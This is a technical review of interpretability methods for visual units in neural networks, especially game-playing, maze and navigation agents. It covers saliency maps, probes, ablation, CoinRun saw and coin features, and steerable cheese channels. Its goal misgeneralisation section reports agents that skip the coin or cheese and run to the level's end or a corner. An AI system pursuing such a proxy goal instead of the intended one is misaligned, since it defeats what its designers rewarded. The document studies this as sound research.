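Even an accurate preferred image is a poor guide to invariance, meaning which changes to an image a unit ignores. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model of a neuron from the visual cortex. The neuron responds to stripes of a certain width and angle, and its response stays above 80% of the maximum wherever the stripes fall. One position produces a slightly stronger response than the rest, so four out of six searches for a preferred image ended at the same picture. A researcher who looked only at that picture would conclude that the position of the stripes mattered.

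They solved this by searching for a batch of images at once, rewarding both high activation and distance between the two most similar images in the batch. They increased the weight on distance until the average activation was about to fall below 90% of the maximum. For every one of 256 units in one layer of a classifier, the resulting images were at least twice as different from one another as those from an ordinary search, and for some units they were up to 100 times as different. Units in a network with random weights were substantially less invariant, so training had increased the invariance.

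Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, take this further with a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts from a reference image that excites the unit, usually its preferred image. A generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the lists and keeps the better ones. Each picture gets two scores:

stretch = ‖h(x) − h(x_ref)‖, to make as large as possible

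squeeze = |a(x) − a(x_ref)|, to make as small as possible

Here x is the new image, x_ref is the reference image and a is the activation of the unit under study. The list h contains either the pixels or the activations of some earlier layer, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The algorithm favours images for which no other image is better on one score without being worse on the other. Swapping the two goals makes it search for small changes to the image that alter the activation a great deal.

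Tausani and colleagues tested the method on networks trained with labels, mainly on output units for categories such as "cup". Across 77 such units, the invariant images, which are meant to keep a unit's activation unchanged, lay at an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference. A black and a white image are 388 apart on this scale, and two unrelated photographs are typically less than 271 apart. The activation still fell by 34% on average. The opposite search, for small changes that reduce the activation, found images that silenced the units completely at a distance of only 72, so the size of a change to an image is a poor guide to its effect on a unit.

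The choice of h determines which kind of invariance the search finds. Stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the pose or the number of objects. In a test with 25 participants, people recognised what the images showed less well when the images came from an ordinary classifier than when they came from one that had also trained on deliberately misleading images. A unit can therefore treat images as equivalent even when people see no object in them.

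The method needs only activations, so it does not depend on how the network was trained. To apply it to a game-playing agent, a researcher would probably need a generator of game screens, like the one Rupprecht and colleagues built.

### Overlap with labelled concepts

Looking at pictures leaves the naming of a unit to the viewer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step for convolutional channels. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the whole collection. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold. The overlap between channel k and concept c is then

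IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the channel's marked region, L is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars count pixels. IoU stands for intersection over union. Both sums run over the images that have labels of the relevant type. If the channel marks 100 pixels in total, the concept covers 300 and they share 40, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector when the score exceeded 0.04, and gave it the name of its best-matching concept.

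The fixed 0.5% threshold keeps scores low for large things, so that cut-off is stricter than it seems. If walls fill 20% of the pixels in a maze, a channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above about 0.025, so it would fail the test even if every pixel it marks is wall. Researchers who apply the method to mazes or game screens would need a different threshold for such concepts.

In the highest convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, people accepted 71% of the automatic names for interpretable units, compared with 91% of the names written by other people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones, partly because Bau and colleagues' collection of labelled photographs had few suitable names for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something outside the collection gets a low score or a wrong name. The collection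 contains no Atari sprites, but a simulator can supply the exact pixels of every object it draws.

In the same work, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to name individual units after concepts. They mixed the 256 channels of that layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information and lets a network make exactly the same decisions. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual channels, although the network did not need this alignment to make its decisions.

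### Attribution

Attribution takes one image and one output, such as the score for moving left, and divides the output among the pixels or hidden units. When the result is a map over the image, researchers often call it a saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Another blurs one small region at a time and measures the change in the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers applied the blurring method to Atari agents. They blurred around every fifth pixel to save time and drew separate maps for the policy and the value.

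Grad-CAM, which Luo and colleagues used on their drone, first gives each channel k a weight αₖ, the gradient of the action's probability averaged over all positions in the channel's map Aₖ. The final map is the sum of αₖAₖ over all channels, with negative values set to zero. To study a hidden unit instead of an action, a researcher can replace the action's probability with the unit's activation.

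Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reward-trained agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims had any further experimental evidence. They then trained their own agents on two Atari games and tested three explanations by changing the state of the game itself, in versions that allow this.

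In Breakout, the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball, and agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the wall. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent aimed at it. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways or reflected the screen, the highlighting did not follow it consistently. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted enemies, seemingly more when they were close to the player. The researchers found almost no relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its highlighting, and moving the enemies barely changed the highlighting.

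In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The score did matter. The agent played worse when the researchers reset, randomised, froze or reversed it, and how much worse depended on the change. Yet the highlighting stayed almost the same under all four changes, and its correlation with the loss of reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The researchers therefore could not use the maps to predict how an intervention would affect the agent's play.

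*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) systematically measures how an agent's maps change, instead of viewing single maps. This is less subjective, but researchers still need to intervene to find out whether the agent depends on a highlighted object. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) argues that researchers still lack a standard for checking such maps, and offers a fully known model of the Atari console as one.

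### Probes and patterns across units

A probe is a simple predictor that a researcher trains on hidden activations. The usual probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "yes" if the total is positive. If it can predict whether an enemy is on the screen from the layer's activations on new images, the layer contains that information in an accessible form. This result does not show that the agent uses the information, or that any single unit carries it, since the probe may combine hundreds of units.

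A probe can also succeed without detecting the thing it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image classifier. They then collected images without horses that the "horse" probe had wrongly accepted, perhaps because the images showed fields or fences, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. The second probe detected horses nearly as well as the first, although it had never been trained on an image of one. Across all the objects, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. An ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come largely from the object's surroundings. An agent's probe for "enemy" might similarly rely on the part of the maze where enemies tend to appear.

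Representational similarity analysis needs no trained predictor. The researcher runs a set of images through a layer and makes a table of the distances between the activation patterns for every pair of images. This table can be compared with one from another network, or with an ideal table in which images of the same object are close together. For the steady unit from the first example alone, the distances show that the conditions group by whether the object is present. The two conditions with the object are 0.1 apart, as are the two without it, while any condition with the object is 0.6 to 0.8 from any condition without it.

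The method makes it easy to compare networks of different sizes, but it can't tie what it finds to a particular unit. The rotation that removed 80% of Bau and colleagues' concept detectors leaves every straight-line distance between patterns unchanged. Two networks can therefore have identical tables even if only one has units that respond to single objects. The tables also don't show which distances matter to the agent's behaviour.

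### Removing units

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a unit. The researcher fixes the unit's activation at a constant, usually zero, and measures how much performance falls. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation reduced the performance of their image classifiers more than fixing them at zero, so researchers should report which constant they used.

They also found that a unit's selectivity did not reliably predict its importance. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

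Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A unit's selectivity predicted the damage to individual categories well, but did not predict the overall loss. Among 365 categories, some large drops will occur by chance, but chance would not explain why these occurred in places with beds. For an agent, the equivalent is to measure the specific behaviour that an object calls for as well as the total score.

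If several units do the same job, removing one may change nothing. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this redundancy as a reason why results from single units can mislead. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a category, its accuracy fell by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) switches off many sets of units and calculates which units tend to be left on when the network still answers correctly.

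Even a large effect shows only that the trained network relies on a unit, not that the task requires such a unit. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that tested whether networks need selective units by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need them, and selectivity sometimes made the networks perform worse.

Recent studies of other kinds of network support Zhou and colleagues' side of the dispute. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that, in an audio network, removing units specific to certain classes of sound harmed performance on those classes more than removing random units did. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a stricter comparison on a small language model. Removing 2,672 of its 36,864 units, all with close counterparts in another model, did far more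 damage than removing five random sets, each with the same number of units from every layer. Neither study tested a vision network trained by reward, but matched random sets would work equally well for an agent.

### The controls a sound claim needs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which saliency maps, probes and even some causal methods gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the people's emotions. Such false positives arise partly because researchers run many tests. Testing the 256 dense units of the 2013 Atari network against ten objects takes 2,560 tests, and at the usual 5% significance level about 128 of them would be positive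 by chance even if no unit responded to any of the objects.

Researchers need an untrained network as a control even if they correct for the number of tests. For example, if the only object on a black game screen is a white ball, an untrained filter with some positive weights and no bias term is active only where the ball is, so its index for the ball is a perfect 1 before any training. Researchers should apply the same measurement, using the same images, to a network with the same design but random weights, and report how much higher the trained network scores. A network trained on shuffled rewards is a stricter comparison.

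A claim about what reward produces also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a striking unit in a single run may be an accident of its starting weights. Unit 17 in one run has no particular relation to unit 17 in the next, so researchers can't match units by number. They can instead check whether each run produces a similar number of units above a fixed level of selectivity, or at least one unit that passes the same test.

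Researchers should measure a unit on different scenes from the ones they used to select it. Choosing the most selective of 256 units and then reporting its selectivity index on the same images exaggerates the result, for the same reason that choosing the best category does. Splitting frames at random does not solve this, because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical. Researchers have to set aside whole episodes, levels or rooms, and to claim that a unit is invariant to lighting or background, they have to test it with lighting or backgrounds that the agent did not meet in training.

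Finally, the researcher has to intervene on both the scene and the unit. Removing an enemy from the screen, and nothing else, tests whether the unit responds to the enemy or to something that usually accompanies it. Ablating the unit then tests whether the agent relies on it. If it does, the agent should get worse at avoiding enemies in particular, and more so than after ablating random units from the same layer. If nothing changes, other units may be doing the same job, so the researcher has to ablate them all together before concluding that the agent doesn't need them.

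## Which object detectors form in networks trained on games, mazes and simulated rooms?

Researchers have reported object detectors in agents that play games, solve mazes and search simulated rooms. In an article about work from 2018, Uber described "self-detecting neurons" in agents that played Seaquest, and showed three ways to visualise them. Later studies also edited hidden units and measured how the agent's behaviour changed. One of the most thorough used the platform game CoinRun.

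### Coins, saws and enemies in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character must get from the left end of a level to a coin at the right end while avoiding moving enemies, circular saws and lava pits. The game generates each level's layout at random. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play the game from one 64-by-64-pixel colour image at a time. Two grey squares in the top left corner of the image showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The only reward was a fixed amount for collecting the coin, so the critic's value is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

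The network had five convolutional layers followed by dense ones. PPO trained all of them for about two billion steps, so reward alone shaped the agent's vision. Most of the readable object detectors were in the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. Each activation in this layer depends on a patch of 24 by 24 pixels, about a seventh of the screen. The detectors were concentrated in one layer partly because of the network's design. In a version with 12 convolutional layers, they were spread over several layers and mixed with channels that were harder to interpret.

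To find out which channels mattered, Hilton and colleagues used attribution to divide the critic's value among the activations in this layer. The simplest way to do this is to multiply each activation by its gradient, but this fails when the output levels off. Suppose the value rises one-for-one with a coin activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the coin's attribution is also zero. Hilton and colleagues instead used integrated gradients, which averages each activation's gradient as all the activations increase together from zero to their actual levels, then multiplies that average by the activation. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the increase and 0 for the second, so the coin's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the amount it added to the value.

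They then put the attributions from a few thousand images in a table, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each channel. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates every row as a sum of a few fixed patterns, in amounts that can't be negative. The method requires non-negative entries, so they put the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows. Each pattern, which they called a feature, is a weighted group of channels that tend to affect the value together. Most features consisted almost entirely of a single channel.

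When Hilton and colleagues factorised the attributions into four features, the image patches that most strongly activated each one showed saws, coins, enemies moving left, and either enemies moving right or the character itself. When they factorised the activations into 16 features instead, many responded to scenery, such as the ends of platforms, the edges of boxes and walls of different heights. Attribution picks out the objects because it counts a response only if it affects the value.

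The researchers named the features by eye, and some of the names are incomplete. When they searched separately at each position for the image that most activated the coin feature, they found that the feature also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which indicates that the character is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so one channel can detect both without causing errors in the game.

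The features sometimes responded to the wrong things. The value once rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the character, grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the saw feature.

### Blinding the agent to a saw

To test whether the agent relied on these features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer to block a chosen feature. This was almost the same as setting all the weights from one channel to zero. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded which hazard caused each failure.

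| Version | Failed at a saw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, but with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

When Hilton and colleagues removed the saw feature from a trained network, the agent failed at saws 34 times as often, but its failures at other hazards stayed almost unchanged. Removing the enemy feature had a little less specific an effect, probably because enemies can turn round. They edited only one trained network and report no edits of random channels, but the comparison between hazards is a fairly strong control, because an edit that made the agent clumsier overall would have increased failures at every hazard.

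The agent could also detect saws without the saw feature, as the last row of the table shows. The edit caused about 39% as many extra failures as making the saws invisible did. Repeating the procedure could raise this to around 50%, but not further without harming other abilities.

### Is a coin channel a template?

The incoming weights of a third-layer channel can't be viewed as a picture, so whether the channel can be called a "template" depends on its preferred image. The two ways of finding that image give different results. The game images that most excite the coin channel contain coins, but the images that Hilton and colleagues synthesised were clouds of colour without any recognisable object.

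The researchers tried to improve these images by shifting them by different amounts between steps, penalising extreme colours, and changing what the search maximised. They also retrained the network with randomly generated sprites and with added noise, and briefly tried training on deliberately misleading images. None of this noticeably helped. The results were comparable to those from an image classifier only in the first layer.

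Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual skill. The game has so few sprites that a few pixels in the right arrangement are enough to identify a coin. Detectors that rely on such shortcuts work on game screens but respond unpredictably to the much wider range of images that the search passes through. Consistent with this, ten combinations of position and channel carried more than 80% of the total attribution in one example image, and a yellow-brown curve was enough to activate the coin feature. The channel responds more strongly to closer matches, but it seems to match a fragment of a coin, perhaps with some of its surroundings, so it is a template only in a loose sense.

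### Do readable detectors need varied levels?

The third layer registers the positions of objects, which CoinRun varies from level to level. This led Hilton and colleagues to the diversity hypothesis: features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. The reasoning for "only if" is that an agent trained on levels with little variety can memorise them and doesn't need features that work in new ones. "If" is a looser claim, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

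To test the hypothesis, researchers chose seven different numbers of levels and trained two networks on each. Two researchers then scored eight features per network on whether each one consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table shows the average of the four scores for each number of levels.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Average share of features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest score |
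|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

The networks trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but only 63% of new ones. In one of these networks, the features focused on irrelevant background objects and the value rose smoothly during each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained.

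The overall trend is large, but the scores are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers were not told the number of levels but could partly guess it from how smooth the value function was, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Between 100 and 1,000 levels, performance on new levels rose but the scores did not.

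Some of their other findings support the hypothesis. CoinRun has few visual patterns and simple rules, and the network's earlier layers seemed to contain mostly memorised colour combinations, while the later ones mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. But the randomly generated sprites added visual variety without making the synthesised images readable, which complicates the hypothesis. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

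In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, next to a wall. A coin feature still formed, but nobody could tell from ordinary levels how much the feature or the agent depended on the coin rather than on the end of the level.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Experimenters can easily move an object away from its usual place in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It learned from colour images through PPO and was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, so its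 vision also came from reward alone.

When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues analysed 5,239 runs in which the routes to the two places split at some point, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese if it was near the corner, a few steps from the split, or close to the split in a straight line. Planning an efficient route doesn't require the straight-line distance, so its influence suggests that the agent reacts to cheese that looks close. The evidence is modest, however, because leaving that distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%.

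Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels that each produce a 16 by 16 map of activations. When they moved the cheese, the activations in 11 of the channels followed it. They picked these channels by eye, without a selectivity index.

The maze grid is 25 squares wide and the agent's image is 64 pixels wide, so a piece of cheese is only two or three pixels across. At that size, colour is probably more useful than shape for finding it. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nobody looked for the hidden units behind this choice, but the result supports the view that a cheese channel maps where a certain colour is rather than recognising the shape of cheese.

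To test what the 11 channels contribute, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations in one maze with those from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, they measured how often the swap changed the agent's most probable action at the square where the two routes split. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position and, to a lesser extent, something else.

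They also ran a control with 11 other channels chosen at random, this time averaging the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the average change was 1.26% with the cheese in random places and 0.88% with it in the same place. For the random channels, it was 0.54% and 0.60%. As expected, only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position differed, but the difference was small. Mini and colleagues concede that it was smaller than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

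### Steering with one activation

In one intervention, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting a position in the map of channel 55 to 5.5. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze, even if this meant ignoring real cheese.

To measure this for every possible target, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the agent would take each step of the shortest path to the target. They then took the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long and short paths were comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, an agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time, though it might still reach the target after a detour.

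Both edits worked better than no edit, but worse than putting real cheese at the target. The network therefore also detects cheese in ways that don't involve these 11 channels, just as the CoinRun network had other ways of detecting saws. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to steer towards. Mini and colleagues had tuned the strength of the edits to maximise their effect, and they compared the results with the unedited network rather than with the same edit in an unrelated channel.

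In another intervention, they ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and recorded the difference across the whole layer. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. The same difference worked in a second maze, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The difference seems to carry the information that there is cheese at a certain place. It does not both raise and lower the agent's interest in cheese, because adding it had no effect.

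Later studies found channels for other parts of a task. Trim and Grayston (2024) identified features for walls and pathways in a maze-trained network. Its agent also tended to move to the top right corner even when there was no goal there. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends the approach to Heist, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys in a fixed order. Negative activations mark the places of interest and disappear as the agent completes each objective. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes channels in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These channels represent the planned movements of boxes, so a picture of a box could not serve as a template for them.

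### Detecting an object without pursuing it

The maze agent often went to the corner even though its cheese channels registered where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues could reproduce this by inserting activations from other mazes. If the cheese in the other maze was near the corner, the agent went to the cheese's location in that maze. If it was far from the corner, the agent ignored the inserted activations, as it often ignored real cheese there. A detector makes an object's position available to later layers, whose weights determine whether the agent goes to it.

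In a clearer case, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022).

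An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so a standard agent should be compared with one that isn't looking for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference could come entirely from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

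The network that Hilton and colleagues had studied also ignored the coins and went right when other researchers ran it on levels where the coins had been moved. Yet this network has a coin feature, which usually had a positive attribution in ordinary levels.

Hilton and colleagues had described how this could happen. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2%, the network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or 3% for one and −1% for the other. Both splits give the same predictions in the training levels, so the prediction error is the same for each. Attribution in those levels shows which split the network has, but not how the agent will act when a coin appears on its own.

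Langosco and colleagues compared the values that their own agent's critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. The actor and critic share their convolutional layers, so the same visual channels supported two different responses, neither directed at the coin.

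When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. In the mazes, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the region where it could appear was quite large.

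An agent can also pursue an object too much. In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. A detector that responds alike to keys and to pictures of them would explain this, but Langosco and colleagues did not examine the hidden units.

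### Targets and obstacles in simulated rooms

Simulated rooms look more varied than mazes, and an agent may have to find many kinds of object in them. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) trained agents in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Some agents had to find a named object, such as a bowl, while others had to reach a point whose distance and direction they continually received as numbers.

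Two agents were trained on each task. One used a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The other used a five-layer convolutional encoder trained only by reward, through the actor's and critic's errors. Both agents passed the output of these networks to a recurrent layer of 512 units, which was also trained by reward.

The agent with the pretrained encoder found the named object in 45.8% of attempts, compared with 12.4% for the agent with the reward-trained encoder. Their success rates were much closer in the task of reaching a point, at 92.5% and 87.8%. The best-known findings about individual units come from the object-finding agent with the pretrained encoder, so they show how reward training uses visual features learned from labels and are not evidence that reward can produce such features.

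To compare the networks on identical views, Dwivedi and colleagues had a person steer through the rooms, with deliberate collisions and repeat visits, and fed the recorded images to every network. The simulator supplied facts about each moment, such as whether the target was visible. They then trained a predictor made of many decision trees to recover these facts from the 512 activations, and tested it in rooms that neither the agents nor the predictor had trained on.

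SHAP divided the credit for each prediction among the units by averaging how much each unit changes the prediction over every possible order of adding them. For example, if there are two units and one changes the prediction by 0.3 when added first and by 0.1 when added second, its share is 0.2.

In the object-finding agent with the pretrained encoder, unit 10 had the most influence on predictions of whether the target was visible, and its activation was high when the target was in view. The target is whichever object the agent has been told to find, so unit 10 can't be a template for a single object such as a bowl. It may not be purely visual, and could signal that the agent is close enough to stop. An attempt counts as successful only if the target is in view and within one metre, and in the example that Dwivedi and colleagues show, the unit's activation was negative when the bowl was three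 metres ahead and positive when it was about one metre away.

Another unit, 402, was highly active when something blocked the way ahead. The predictor's estimate of whether the space ahead was free, based on all 512 activations, had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. This was much higher than for the reward-trained encoder or for either of two control networks with untrained recurrent layers.

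Dwivedi and colleagues then removed groups of units by fixing them at their average activations. Removing 10 units that carried target visibility made the agent's routes to the object much less efficient, and removing more of them also lowered its success rate. Removing 50 random units had no significant effect. Removing units that carried free space made the routes somewhat less efficient but raised the success rate, possibly because the agent explored more. These results show that the agent relied on the target-visibility units, but the evidence that it relied on the free-space units is mixed.

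The agent with the reward-trained encoder is more relevant here, and its best results came when the task was to reach a point. When Dwivedi and colleagues replaced its distance and direction readings with noise, leaving only the images, its units predicted free space ahead better than those of an untrained network with the same design. The network had therefore learned something about visible obstacles from reward. But removing up to 50 of the units that carried this information had almost no effect on how well the agent navigated. Removing only six units that carried the distance to the target, which the agent received directly as a number, severely impaired navigation.

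Agents can get information about free space without vision. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) found that agents with no visual input developed map-like memories from which free space and collisions could be predicted. The test with noisy readings matters because a unit that predicts obstacles is a visual detector only if it responds to the image.

SHAP rankings can also be misleading. Unit 311 ranked highest for predicting how far the point-reaching agent had moved from its start, but its activation was almost constant, with a variance of about 0.000000005, so it can't have tracked the distance on its own. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the predictor may have combined it with a unit that encoded the distance to the target.

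### Sparse autoencoders

Dwivedi and colleagues examined units one at a time and acknowledged that several together might encode something that no single unit does. In the point-reaching agent with the reward-trained encoder, they removed half of the units that had seemed irrelevant to everything they tested. Success fell from 87.9% to 57.8%, so those units evidently carried something useful.

A sparse autoencoder is a newer tool for finding information spread across units. This second network converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from the list. Each number corresponds to a direction across many units, which may be easier to interpret than any single unit. Matrix factorisation was also used to find such directions in the CoinRun network, but it produced only a few, and most were single channels.

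Two recent studies apply the method to robots that receive camera images and written instructions, looking for features linked to success and failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains an autoencoder on 500 recorded attempts, with 2,048 features of which only 64 can be active at once. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also uses an autoencoder. Neither robot's network was trained only by reward. DreamerV3 wasn't either, because its encoder also learns to reconstruct images. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) found small groups of connected units that store the agent's memories. Editing these groups changed its behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average.

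DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, applied sparse autoencoders to a network that had learned a simple task through Q-learning. The autoencoders produced some features that people could interpret, but also many that never became active. DuPlessie concludes that the method still needs adapting to reinforcement learning.

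## When do hidden units ignore lighting and background?

A unit that detects an object can also respond to the scenery around it. In CoinRun, for example, a yellow-brown curve in the scenery activated the coin feature. How far a unit ignores lighting and background depends first on its incoming weights. The four-pixel object (1, 0, 0, 1) illustrates what weights are needed.

A unit with weights (1, 0, 0, 1) has a summed input of 2 when the image is (1, 0, 0, 1), a pattern on a black background. If uniform light adds c to every pixel, the image becomes (1 + c, c, c, 1 + c) and the sum rises by 2c.

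When a unit's weights add up to zero, anything that adds the same amount to every pixel cancels. For example, given the pixels (1 + c, c, c, 1 + c), where c is the brightness added to every pixel, a unit with weights (1, −1, −1, 1) computes (1 + c) − c − c + (1 + c) = 2 for any c. A blank wall gives 0. The unit therefore responds to the contrast between the object and its surroundings.

Added light of this kind resembles haze or glare. Turning up a lamp instead multiplies every pixel by the same factor, because each surface reflects a fixed share of the light. If all the light doubles, the image becomes (2 + 2c, 2c, 2c, 2 + 2c) and the sum rises from 2 to 4. Other weights would not help, since doubling every input doubles any weighted sum.

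A network can still compensate for changes in lighting with a nonlinear step. Suppose two units both receive the contrast a, and the second also adds a constant of −1. With the usual activation function, ReLU, they output a and a − 1 whenever a is above 1. A later unit that subtracts the second output from the first then produces exactly 1, even though both outputs vary with the lamp.

### When training removes the response to light

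Weights change only when there is a prediction error, so lighting has to cause errors before training can make a unit ignore it. When the four-pixel network had a trainable constant and always trained in light of 0.5, its weights ended at about (0.50, −0.17, −0.17, 0.50), with a constant of −0.33. These weights add up to 0.67, so the unit responds to uniform light. At a brightness of 0.5, the constant cancels this response exactly, so the predictions are correct and the weights stop changing.

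Now let the light vary between 0 and 1:

| Image | Pixels | Predicted | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, bright | (2, 1, 1, 2) | 1.33 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Wall, bright | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Object, dark | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 1 | +0.33 |
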